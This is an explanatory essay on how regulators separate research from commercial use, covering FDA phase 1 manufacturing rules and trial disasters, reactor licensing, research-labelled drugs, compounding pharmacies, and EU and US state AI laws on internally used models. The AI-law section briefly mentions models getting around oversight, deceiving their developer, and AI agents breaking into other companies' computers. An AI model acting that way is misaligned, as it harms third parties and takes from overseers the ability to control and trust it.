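Other commenters worried about who would check the work. In a drug factory, a separate quality unit decides whether to release each batch. FDA's advice would let one person both make and release a phase 1 drug, but only in very limited circumstances and only if that person was trained in quality control. Staff at small reactors have the same difficulty keeping reviews of experiments independent.

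One commenter argued that the cost of full compliance was useful because it kept out people who couldn't or wouldn't follow GMP. FDA replied that it had never claimed the standards in Part 211 were too high a barrier, only that it had written them for commercial manufacturing. That explains why Part 211 was the wrong test of competence, but FDA did not replace it with another, relying instead on the IND review to keep careless manufacturers out.

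### What FDA no longer expects companies to file

In June 2026, as part of a government initiative called Operation TrialBlazer, FDA presented a new table of manufacturing information that companies generally don't need to file for a first human trial. The undated table, *Regulatory Flexibilities and Clarifications*, covers small-molecule drugs, which include most pills. FDA has a matching table for proteins made by genetic engineering.

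Before first testing a drug in people, a company doesn't need to have chosen the drug's final form or how it will make the drug commercially. It also doesn't need to set a shelf life or file data validating its laboratory tests. FDA doesn't expect a risk assessment for nitrosamines, a group of probable carcinogens found in common blood pressure medicines in 2018. Nitrosamines matter mainly to people who take a medicine for years, and a volunteer may take an experimental drug for only a week.

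FDA still wants information about hazards that could hurt someone in a short trial. The company must give the drug's structure, list its impurities, including any that might damage DNA, and set limits for them. It must test an injectable drug for sterility and bacterial toxins. It must also show that the drug will stay stable during the trial, though a seven-day trial needs much less evidence than a long one.

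The 2008 exemption changed the rules for making a phase 1 drug, while the 2026 table covers what a company must tell FDA about it. The two are connected because FDA defended the exemption partly by promising a thorough review of the manufacturing information in each IND, and reviewers have less to work with if companies file less. Reviewers would learn little about the danger of a short trial from most of the items FDA dropped, so the loss is probably small, but FDA can't keep cutting what companies file and still present the review as the main safeguard.

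FDA describes the table as a clarification. In *IND Applications for Clinical Investigations*, the agency says that some companies send more manufacturing information than a first trial needs. It claims that sticking to the minimum can save 6 to 12 months, but announced this figure without explaining how it was calculated. If the saving is real, these companies have been spending up to a year on work FDA didn't want. They may well have had a reason, because a clinical hold can cost a small company more than a few unnecessary tests.

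The policy behind the table is largely a response to foreign competition. FDA (2026) said in September that first human trials can take up to two years in the United States, much longer than in China or Australia. According to Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials*, China overtook the United States in share of the world's phase 1 trials in 2021. Australia is faster partly because sponsors of most early trials only have to notify the regulator, while an ethics committee reviews the trial.

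FDA is also running a pilot programme in which a company prepares its IND with help from a research institution, and the agency reviews each part as it is ready. Companies can apply until 30 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*, FDA's standards and its power to impose a hold stay the same. The agency goes further in its 2027 budget request, Mondaq reports, by proposing a faster alternative to the IND for some phase 1 trials. Congress would then have to decide how much FDA review to keep before those trials begin.

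### The European rule

The European Union has no general exemption for phase 1, so a company that makes a trial drug there needs a manufacturing authorisation and must follow GMP from the first human dose. A Qualified Person, a named expert with legal duties, must certify each batch before anyone takes it. One commenter on the 2008 rule complained that following FDA's advice on releasing batches would break this requirement.

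The difference is smaller in the factory than in law. Under the EU's GMP guide, the maker of a trial drug isn't expected to validate its process as fully as a commercial manufacturer, although sterilisation must meet the commercial standard. In effect, European regulators apply the same rules to both, but with different degrees of strictness, as the IAEA does with reactors. Europe adds requirements for an authorised site and for an independent person to certify each batch before release.

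An American company that plans to run trials in both the United States and Europe has to meet the European rules anyway, so the exemption most helps companies and universities that will run phase 1 only in the United States.

### Three trials that went wrong

Phase 1 trials usually include at most 80 people, which limits how many a dangerous drug can hurt but doesn't reduce the risk to each of them. Other things can also go wrong, as they did in three well-known disasters.

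On 13 March 2006, while FDA was still taking comments on its proposed exemption, six healthy men in a London hospital received the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412. TeGenero, a small German company, hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating T cells, which help direct the immune system. Within 90 minutes all six had severe immune reactions, followed by organ failure. All of them survived, though one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

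British investigators found no fault in how the drug was made or given. The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, 500 times less than the 50 that monkeys had tolerated. That dose was still too high because the antibody activated human T cells far more strongly than monkey T cells.

A different calculation, of the share of targets the antibody would occupy, would have given a warning. For a 70-kilogram man the dose was 7 milligrams, which spread through about 2.5 litres of blood plasma. That concentration is roughly ten times the one at which the antibody occupies half of its targets on T cells. The share occupied is usually calculated as C / (C + K), where C is the concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half. With C at ten times K, the share is 10/11, or about 90 percent, so the first human dose was enough to produce close to the largest effect the drug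 could have.

FDA pointed out in 2008 that nobody had submitted the London trial to it under an IND. That was a weak defence of the American system, because British regulators had reviewed the trial in advance, accepted a wrong calculation and approved it.

The trial's staff had also started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so the last volunteer received the drug before anyone understood how ill the first would become. With a day between the first two men, the same dose would probably have injured one person. The harm depended on how many people took the drug before anyone knew what it did, and a cap of 80 on the whole trial has no bearing on that.

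An expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended changes to first human trials in December 2006, and European regulators issued guidance on these trials the next year. Under the guidance, companies testing high-risk drugs should estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, start there, and leave time between dosing the first volunteers. In 2026, FDA published draft guidance on using computer models to estimate that lowest dose.

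Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, volunteered for a study of how lungs keep their airways open. She inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood pressure drug, on 4 May 2001 and died of lung failure about a month later. The first of the three people who took the drug in the study had developed a cough and shortness of breath, and the researcher continued without reporting this to the review board.

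Nobody had filed an investigational new drug application (IND). The researcher was using a chemical to study the body, not developing a drug, and might have thought of the study as physiology. But whether FDA requires an IND doesn't depend on whether someone hopes to sell anything. The study also didn't qualify for the exemption for marketed drugs, which, according to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, generally doesn't cover a new way of taking a drug that significantly raises the risk. FDA had withdrawn approval of hexamethonium in the 1970s, and the approval had never covered inhaling it.

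The researcher had bought the hexamethonium from a chemical supplier that sold it for laboratory use. Nobody had made it to a standard fit for people, so there were no manufacturing controls to relax. FDA nevertheless said in 2008 that investigations had found no evidence that manufacturing caused any of the injuries its critics had cited.

The lack of FDA review was probably the decisive failure. FDA's reviewers would have asked for evidence that inhaling hexamethonium was safe, and there was very little. They might also have found reports from the 1950s, missed in the researcher's literature search, that linked the drug to lung damage.

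In July 2001 the federal office that oversees human research suspended nearly all federally funded human studies at Johns Hopkins for several days, and in 2003 FDA sent the researcher a warning letter. Review boards are now sometimes too cautious. FDA complains that some routinely demand a letter confirming that a trial is exempt, even when it clearly is.

In January 2016 a volunteer died in Rennes, France, after taking an experimental painkiller called BIA 10-2474 for several days. Four others in his group had neurological injuries. The Portuguese company Bial had developed the drug, and a contractor, Biotrial, ran the trial, which French regulators and an ethics committee had approved.

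A scientific committee appointed by the French medicines agency found no sign of a manufacturing fault. It concluded that the drug had probably acted on something other than the enzyme it was supposed to block, and it criticised the doses. The injured men had taken 50 milligrams a day, up from 20 in the previous group. The committee estimated that 50 milligrams was 10 to 40 times the dose needed to block the enzyme completely, so the company had little to learn from going that high.

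More than 80 people had already taken the drug in smaller amounts or as single doses, without serious harm. A trial can therefore reach FDA's usual size for phase 1 and still give someone a dose that nobody has taken before. Biotrial also missed a chance to limit the harm. After the first man went to hospital on a Sunday evening, its staff gave the rest of his group another dose the next morning, before finding out what was wrong with him.

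European guidance on first-in-human trials used to concentrate on the first dose. In 2017, regulators extended it to the later parts of a trial, when groups of volunteers take higher and repeated doses. Companies now have to justify a maximum dose in advance and say which reactions will make them stop.

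## Commercial activity carried on under a research label

Once a drug enters a larger trial, it permanently loses its phase 1 exemption from the FDA's manufacturing regulations. Other lighter tiers have lacked this cut-off. Power companies have built full-size power stations under research licences, and online sellers have sold weight-loss injections as laboratory chemicals. A Massachusetts pharmacy shipped drugs to much of the country under an exemption meant for filling individual prescriptions.

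### Power stations licensed as research

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, could issue commercial licences for a type of reactor only after finding in writing that the type was developed enough to have "practical value" for industry or commerce. Until then, a power company could apply only under section 104(b), which covered research and development leading to a demonstration of that value.

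The AEC considered the question several times but never made the finding, according to the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *American Public Power Ass'n v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). As a result, until late 1970 the AEC licensed every nuclear power station in the country under the research and development section, however much electricity the station would sell.

This was reasonable for the first stations. In the mid-1960s the reactors in operation produced up to about 200 megawatts of electricity and could not compete with conventional plants on cost. But companies were already designing and building reactors of more than 600 megawatts without government money. In January 1966 the AEC decided that "practical value" meant being able to compete on cost. It would not rely on forecasts and wanted operating results from plants of 400 to 500 megawatts, which nobody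 had finished building.

The research label let a power company avoid an antitrust review, but it probably made little difference to safety, because the licensing procedure was essentially the same under both sections. Before issuing a commercial licence, but not a research licence, the AEC had to notify the attorney general, who had up to 90 days to advise whether the licence would help to create or maintain a monopoly.

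In November 1966 Duke Power applied to build three reactors in Oconee County, South Carolina, at an estimated cost of $341 million. They would add about 40 percent to the company's generating capacity. Eleven North Carolina towns that bought electricity from Duke wanted a share in the project and worried about the terms on which Duke would sell them the power. The towns argued that the reactors were commercial and needed commercial licences. Municipal utilities in Massachusetts raised similar objections to the Vermont Yankee plant.

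The AEC answered that a power company could sensibly bet on forecasts, but that the law required the agency to have more than a strong belief that the next plants would run at the expected cost. The towns thought this standard was so strict that it defeated the purpose of the act. By February 1968 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was telling audiences the country had more than 85 nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or planned.

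The D.C. Circuit sided with the AEC in *Cities of Statesville v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969). The majority deferred to the agency's expertise and found some market support for its doubts, since three New York utilities were investing $170 million in an oil-fired plant. Judge Harold Leventhal agreed with the result but thought the majority had deferred too much. He reasoned that engineers can judge what a reactor will cost to run, but whether an agency's standard is so strict that it frustrates what Congress wanted is a legal question. He also noted that the AEC had told Congress that the main reasons for separating the two kinds of licence had faded, because nuclear fuel was no longer scarce.

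All the judges agreed that a construction permit for research could not turn automatically into a 40-year research licence to sell power. If the AEC found practical value before the reactors were ready to run, it would have to issue commercial operating licences, with the antitrust review. The AEC's lawyers told the court that the agency could decide the question of practical value in about 1970.

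Congress acted first. *Public Law 91-560*, signed on 19 December 1970, abolished the finding and required a section 103 licence for any new reactor built for industrial or commercial purposes. Under the old rule, the AEC could keep waiting for better evidence that a technology had been proven. The type of licence now depended on the plant's purpose, and Duke was clearly building at Oconee to sell electricity.

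Under the law, anyone who already had a construction permit under section 104(b) would get an operating licence under the same section, and the towns that had objected could request an antitrust review before the plants started. In 1993, the D.C. Circuit accepted that these plants could also renew their licences under section 104(b) without a new antitrust review. Duke's Oconee reactors are still running, so the company has sold electricity for about half a century under a section headed "Medical Therapy and Research and Development".

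### Private test reactors under the Department of Energy

In the 1960s an agency declined to move companies out of a research tier, but in 2025 President Trump moved companies into one by executive order. He signed the order on 23 May, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). In it he found that advanced reactors built under the auspices of the Department of Energy (DOE), "and not to produce commercial electric power", would be for research purposes.

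The finding matters because of a 1974 law that split the AEC's work between the NRC and the agency that became DOE. Under that law, the NRC licenses a demonstration reactor meant to show that its design is suitable for commercial use, but DOE can itself authorise a reactor whose purpose is research. The order also relies on an Atomic Energy Act exemption for reactors built "under contract with and for the account of" DOE.

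Trump told DOE to set up a pilot programme outside the national laboratories and approve at least three reactors, with the goal that each would reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 DOE chose 11 projects from 10 companies. Five privately developed reactors had started under DOE authorisation by late November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026):

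| Reactor | Company | First criticality (2026) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Groves | Oklo | 5 August | Lockhart, Texas |

The Department of Energy (DOE) celebrated the first four reactors as more than the president had asked for. But his order called for reactors outside the national laboratories, and three of the four were at one, so the result is less impressive on a strict reading. Unity also entered through a later DOE initiative, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. Two more small reactor designs, one from Los Alamos National Laboratory and one from Westinghouse, reached criticality in 2026 at a government test centre in Nevada, but they were not part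 of DOE's two programmes for private reactors.

The government argues that the usual route has produced hardly any advanced reactors, and that Idaho National Laboratory, once the main place for testing new designs, stopped building new ones in the 1970s. The Breakthrough Institute's *Making DOE's Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program Work* calls prototypes the missing stage between a design and a commercial plant, and argues that companies need operating experience before they can design a good power station or give the NRC good evidence about one. DOE still reviews each project. A company must get a preliminary and then a final safety analysis approved and pass a readiness review before it can start the reactor.

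Critics object to the "test" label and to DOE's role as safety reviewer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives by Department of Energy* calls the label legally dubious and a way around the NRC. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, described DOE as a "self-regulated body" in Inside Climate News' *Department of Energy Announces the Selection of 11 Projects*. DOE is promoting these reactors, and the 1974 law was supposed to separate promotion from regulation. NPR (2025) reported that the NRC was only consulting on the programme. In November 2025, DOE's nuclear office emailed universities asking for volunteers to help speed up safety reviews.

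The reactors have posed little safety risk so far. DOE described both Mark-0 and Unity as zero-power tests, meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat, and so left almost no decay heat after shutdown. The risk will grow as the companies raise the power. Antares has already taken Mark-0 apart and plans to run its successor at full electrical power for six months in 2027. Another company, Radiant, plans the equivalent of 60 days at full power.

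The legal claim is harder to defend, mostly because of how DOE and the companies describe the programme. DOE told applicants that it was not for demonstrating commercial suitability, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE opens pilot program to authorize test reactors outside national labs*, but also promised approved designs a fast track to NRC licensing. Last Energy's reactor in Texas, which was waiting for its readiness review in November, will use the same full-scale core as the 20-megawatt plant the company wants to sell. Last Energy says this will let it validate commercial-ready performance, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis*. That is hard to distinguish from demonstrating commercial suitability.

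Describing a reactor as built "for the account of" DOE is also odd when the company pays to design, build, run and dismantle it. The government's best reply is probably that the order depends on DOE having enough control over the reactor, whoever pays, and that nobody is selling the power. Prototypes fall between research and production, but in 1974 Congress put reactors meant to prove a commercial design under the NRC's authority.

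The main legal limit on the programme is that DOE can't license a commercial power reactor, so a company that wants to sell electricity has to go to the NRC. A rule of October 2026 lets applicants use DOE and military test data (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*), so the NRC will judge the commercial plant partly on evidence gathered outside its supervision. FDA also relies on safety data that companies produce before approval, but under GLP it can inspect how they produced the data.

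The order defines commercial use only in terms of electricity, which leaves out isotopes. Oklo (2026) says experience with Groves will directly inform Groves-2 Forge, a planned pilot plant for isotopes such as lutetium-177, which doctors use to treat cancer. DOE has selected that plant for the Launch Pad too. If Oklo sells the isotopes, the plant will be operating commercially without meeting the order's definition of commercial use. At an NRC-licensed research reactor, the cost of making isotopes for sale would probably count towards the cap on commercial spending.

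### Weight-loss drugs sold to "researchers"

Reactor developers have to persuade the government to accept the research label. Online drug sellers simply print it on the bottle.

Many websites sell unapproved versions of semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients in the weight-loss drugs Wegovy and Zepbound, as vials of powder marked "for research use only" or "not for human consumption". Customers mix the powder with water and inject it.

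The label refers to an FDA exemption that lets companies ship an unapproved drug without an IND if the buyer will use it only in laboratory animals or in test tubes. The shipment must carry a warning that the drug is not for humans. The seller must also take care to confirm that the buyer regularly does this kind of work and will really use the drug for it, and must keep records of each shipment. A website that sells a vial to anyone with a credit card does not meet these requirements.

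FDA decides what a product is for by looking at the seller's "objective intent". Its regulations let it infer that intent from advertising, statements by the seller's staff, the product's design and the circumstances of sale. A label is only one piece of evidence and can't outweigh everything else the seller does. The agency amended the rule in 2021 to clarify that a company's knowledge that some customers use a product in an unapproved way does not by itself create a new intended use. This protects a chemical supplier whose customer misleads it, but not a seller that describes how much weight people lose.

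In December 2024 FDA sent warning letters to four online sellers, including Summit Research Peptides, and in February 2025 it sent one to USApeptide.com. Because the sellers' marketing described effects on the human body, FDA concluded that they were selling unapproved drugs for people despite the disclaimers. A warning letter carries no penalty, and the company normally has 15 working days to reply. If it continues the sales, the government can seize the products, seek an injunction or bring criminal charges.

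Sellers cannot easily evade FDA's approach by wording a label carefully, but the approach is slow. Officials have to find each seller, collect its claims and write a letter, while the seller can delete the claims or open another website under a new name. The case is harder to prove if a seller says nothing about weight loss, though FDA could still cite other evidence, such as the sale of syringes or sterile water alongside the powder.

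The buyer of a research vial has none of the safeguards that FDA relied on when it relaxed its manufacturing rules for phase 1 trials. Nobody independent has checked whether the powder is sterile, or even whether it is the right drug.

### A pharmacy the size of a factory

In the fourth case, the company misused an exemption for small-scale pharmacy, not one for research. The case is relevant because both kinds of exemption are justified by the small quantity of drug and the few people exposed, and because the company kept operating under the lighter rules after it had outgrown that justification.

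Compounding is traditionally the preparation of a medicine for one patient. A pharmacist might leave out a dye that the patient is allergic to, or turn a tablet into a liquid for a child. In 1997 Congress exempted compounded drugs from FDA approval and from the GMP regulations if the pharmacist had a prescription for an identified patient. State pharmacy boards did most of the routine supervision.

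The New England Compounding Center in Framingham, Massachusetts, had a pharmacy licence but made injections in bulk for hospitals and clinics around the country. It was supposed to have a prescription for each patient, and when prescriptions were missing its staff made them up, some in names such as Michael Jackson and Freddie Mae. The FDA inspected the company in the early 2000s and sent it a warning letter in 2006.

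FDA's legal position was weak. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the 1997 law's limits on advertising, and appeals courts then disagreed about whether the rest of the exemption and its conditions were still in force. FDA could still inspect and send letters, but in parts of the country it was unclear which rules separated a pharmacy from a manufacturer.

In September 2012 doctors in Tennessee noticed a cluster of patients with fungal meningitis. All had received injections for back pain of a steroid made by the same company. Its staff had made the drug in unsanitary conditions and shipped some of it before the sterility test results came back. The company shipped about 17,000 vials from three contaminated batches, and clinics injected roughly 14,000 people. By October 2013 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 751 cases in 20 states and 64 deaths. Federal prosecutors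 later put the death toll above 100.

Congress could tolerate lighter rules for pharmacists largely because a pharmacist who contaminates one prescription may kill one person. The New England Compounding Center produced as much as a small factory without a factory's quality controls. In 2017 a jury convicted its head, Barry Cadden, of racketeering and fraud but acquitted him of second-degree murder.

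In November 2013 Congress passed the Drug Quality and Security Act, which removed the unconstitutional advertising limits from the 1997 exemption, so the exemption clearly applied nationwide again. The act also created a new class of business, the outsourcing facility. A company that registers as one may make drugs in bulk without a prescription for each patient and sell them to hospitals in other states. It doesn't need FDA approval for each drug, but it must follow GMP, report serious side effects, give FDA a list of its products twice a year and accept inspections scheduled according to risk.

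Registration is voluntary, but a pharmacy that doesn't register has to stay within the old exemption, which requires a prescription for each patient. If it does neither, its products are unapproved drugs and FDA can act against it. Still, fewer than 100 facilities are registered, so most compounding remains under state supervision.

Weight-loss drugs have since strained the old exemption again. While semaglutide and tirzepatide were in short supply, pharmacies could legally make copies, and telehealth companies sold them on a very large scale, with a prescription for every customer. FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Some companies kept selling slightly altered doses as personalised medicine. The prescriptions are real this time, but requiring one for each patient doesn't limit how many patients a business can have.

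### Caps, judgements and middle tiers

Congress and the regulators used three different remedies, and each has a weakness that the others partly cover.

A statutory cap, like the limits on how much of a research reactor's cost can go to commercial work, is the easiest rule to apply. The owner can tell in advance whether it exceeds the cap, and the agency can't put off the decision as the AEC did with practical value. But owners can plan their commercial work to stay just under the limit. A cap also has to measure something relevant. A limit on the number of vials shipped each month would have exposed the New England Compounding Center years before the outbreak if someone had counted them, but it would do little about hundreds of websites that each sell a few vials.

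Judging actual use, as FDA does with research peptides, works better against a false label. That test would have settled the Oconee question the day Duke filed its application. But the regulator has to find out what people are doing, usually after they have started. FDA's task is easier because the sellers have to advertise to strangers. A company that used an experimental AI model for its own commercial work would not need to advertise, so a regulator would have to rely on the company's records or on-site inspectors.

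A middle tier helps when an activity is legitimate but fits neither existing class. Hospitals needed bulk supplies of some compounded drugs, and after 2013 they could buy them legally from a supplier that followed GMP. But a middle tier attracts mainly companies that are willing to comply. Cadden's company had been inventing patients to avoid existing rules, so it seems unlikely to have volunteered for stricter ones.

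DOE's pilot programme looks rather like a middle tier for reactors, for prototypes that are too commercial for a university licence but not ready for a full commercial one. Congress designed the tier for drug compounders and specified the obligations that came with their exemption, whereas the president created the reactor programme by finding that prototypes are research. Congress could create a separate tier for prototypes, with a fast NRC review and limits on power and running time. Last Energy would then not need to claim that the core of its commercial product is an experiment.

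## How AI laws separate research, training and internal use

Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have written rules that affect AI models a developer uses but never sells. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations and never releases it. Only a handful of models have passed even 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The company's engineers in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin use the model to write most of the company's code, including code for older AI products that bring in $5 billion a year.

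The coding in this example is already common. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's code (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Keeping the model private is also plausible. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers may hold back their best models to stay ahead of competitors, possibly for as long as the models are in use. Staff may also use a version without the safeguards customers get, and may let it run code on company servers or start training runs.

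### The European research exemptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems, such as chatbots and coding tools. It has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, the large trained models that such systems run on. Two of the Act's provisions exempt research.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts a system or model that someone developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Like American reactor law, the exemption depends on purpose, but it is much stricter. A research reactor can do a good deal of commercial work, while a single commercial use could disqualify an AI model. Kwon and Casper think the exemption is meant for cases such as models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour.

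The in-house model doesn't qualify, because it writes code for products. Kwon and Casper think it wouldn't qualify even if it only helped build the company's next model, since that is product development rather than science.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It depends on timing, much like the phase 1 exemption from the drug factory regulations. But a drug company has to leave phase 1 to sell its drug, whereas a developer can profit from an AI model for years without releasing it. If only a sale could end the exemption, a model kept in-house could count as in development for as long as the developer used it.

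### Whether "own use" covers a company's own staff

The exemption in Article 2(8) also ends when a company puts a system into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying it "for own use". On a natural reading, the company did this when it gave its engineers a coding tool. Kwon and Casper adopt this reading, which they credit to Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Pistillo co-wrote, reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

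Article 3(11) concerns systems, but the duties for general-purpose models depend on whether the model itself is on the market. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a provider's own model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that writes code for a company's engineers usually has an interface, tools and a connection to the company's files, so it is part of a system. On this reading, the in-house model is legally on the market even though nobody can buy it.

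There are good objections to this. Placing something on the market normally means supplying it to someone else. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. Recital 97 also exempts a provider's own model when it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

That exception probably doesn't help the company, because its model writes the code of products it sells, which seems fairly essential to them. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk, the act's term for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. The recital excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market, but the in-house model is already doing commercial work. The broad reading therefore seems better for a model this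 large, but much weaker for a small model that sorts the company's email. Kwon and Casper describe the boundaries as untested.

Location also matters, because the definition covers own use in the Union. The in-house model falls within the definition because engineers in Dublin use it. If the company stopped them from using the model, it would have a much better case that the act doesn't apply, although the risk from the model would hardly change.

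### When the European duties begin

The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Above 10^25 operations, the act presumes systemic risk. The in-house model used 30 times that amount.

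*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that passing the training compute threshold of 10^25 is sufficient but not necessary. The Commission can also designate a smaller model after considering factors such as its test results, training data and number of users. The number of users is a poor guide to the hazard of an in-house model, which may have only a few hundred users and still be able to alter the company's servers. The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods improve.

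A provider whose model poses systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address when the other duties begin. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* notes that they are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the act. A model's lifecycle starts with the first large pre-training run, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Pre-training is the early, usually very large stage in which the model learns to predict text. The systemic-risk duties apply throughout the lifecycle, so they cover work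 that the company might otherwise call research.

Any later work the original developer does on the model, including further training to specialise it, belongs to the same lifecycle. Only another company can create a legally new model by modifying it. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, a customer that uses more than 2 × 10^25 on retraining becomes the provider of a new model, though its duties cover only the modification.

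The lifecycle rule determines when duties begin for a model the act covers, but not whether the act covers a model that stays inside the company. If two companies did identical pre-training runs, the one planning a release would have duties from the first day, while the other could claim to be doing exempt development. The regulator would then have to judge the second company's intentions, probably from documents that only the company has.

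### The Code of Practice

Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, to show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle". They must evaluate a model again when its training compute, the compute it uses while running, its access to tools and other resources, or certain other quantities cross set thresholds. This suits internal use quite well, because a company can make a model more dangerous by connecting it to more tools, without training it further or releasing it.

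Signatories choose their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable in each. They also judge when a change has "materially undermined" their earlier safety case. This judgment resembles the section 50.59 test for reactor experiments, but a reactor owner compares the experiment with a safety report that the NRC holds.

An AI developer may not have to file the equivalent. The Code requires a detailed Model Report, with test results and a description of what the model can do, when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal models European regulators mainly get the company's safety framework, a general description of its procedures. This fits poorly with their broad reading of "own use", because if Recital 97 does put the in-house model on the market, the company should have to file a Model Report too.

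### California's two triggers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

SB 53 has no research exemption, according to its full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train. Experiments on smaller models fall outside the law whether or not they count as research, but even a small experiment on a frontier model is covered.

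The total includes later training, so if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model exceeds the threshold partway through reinforcement learning. The company's duties can begin earlier, because a "frontier developer" is anyone who has started training a model whose total, including the compute they still plan to use, exceeds the threshold.

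The law then separates release from internal use. It defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party", unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore let outside testers evaluate a model without deploying it. Before or when it deploys a new model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. The company in the example never deploys its model, so it doesn't have to publish a report.

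A "large frontier developer" has annual revenue above $500 million, including that of its affiliates. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Several parts of the framework concern unreleased models:

- The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
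- It must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around its oversight.
- It must describe how it protects unreleased models from theft and tampering.

The company must also follow its framework, and each violation can cost it up to $1 million. Every three months it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

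SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". A model that writes most of a company's code surely meets any sensible definition, but a model that 20 researchers use for a month might not. The word appears only in the requirement about deciding to use a model. The requirements to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries cover any internal use. Kwon and Casper treat the missing definition as a critical weakness because they read the internal duties as applying only to extensive use, which somewhat overstates the problem.

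The phrase "any assessment" may be a bigger weakness in the summaries. A company whose framework provides for few assessments has little to summarise, and the law gives the office no power to reject the framework.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Thefts of models and losses of control count only if they cause death or injury. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk and certain kinds of deception by the model against its developer. If the in-house model broke into another company's computers and injured nobody, as AI agents did in 2026, the developer would often not have to report it.

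### A company with nothing to sell

The revenue test works badly for internal use. Suppose another company raises $10 billion from investors, trains the same model and keeps it for its own research. Without customers it has no revenue, so it isn't a large frontier developer unless an affiliate has enough revenue. It therefore doesn't have to write a risk framework or send summaries.

The company would still have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers. But the law's civil penalties for failing to report an incident or making a misleading statement apply only to large developers. There is a reasonable case for using a revenue test to spare small businesses the paperwork, but the test also spares companies that keep their best models internal until they have a product to sell, however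 large their training runs. New York and Illinois use the same $500 million revenue threshold.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's definitions of a frontier model and deployment, and requires similar frameworks and summaries. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

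| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Changing the three-month schedule for summaries | Developer gives written notice | State office must agree | State agency must agree |
| Filing before developing or operating a model | No | Yes | Yes |
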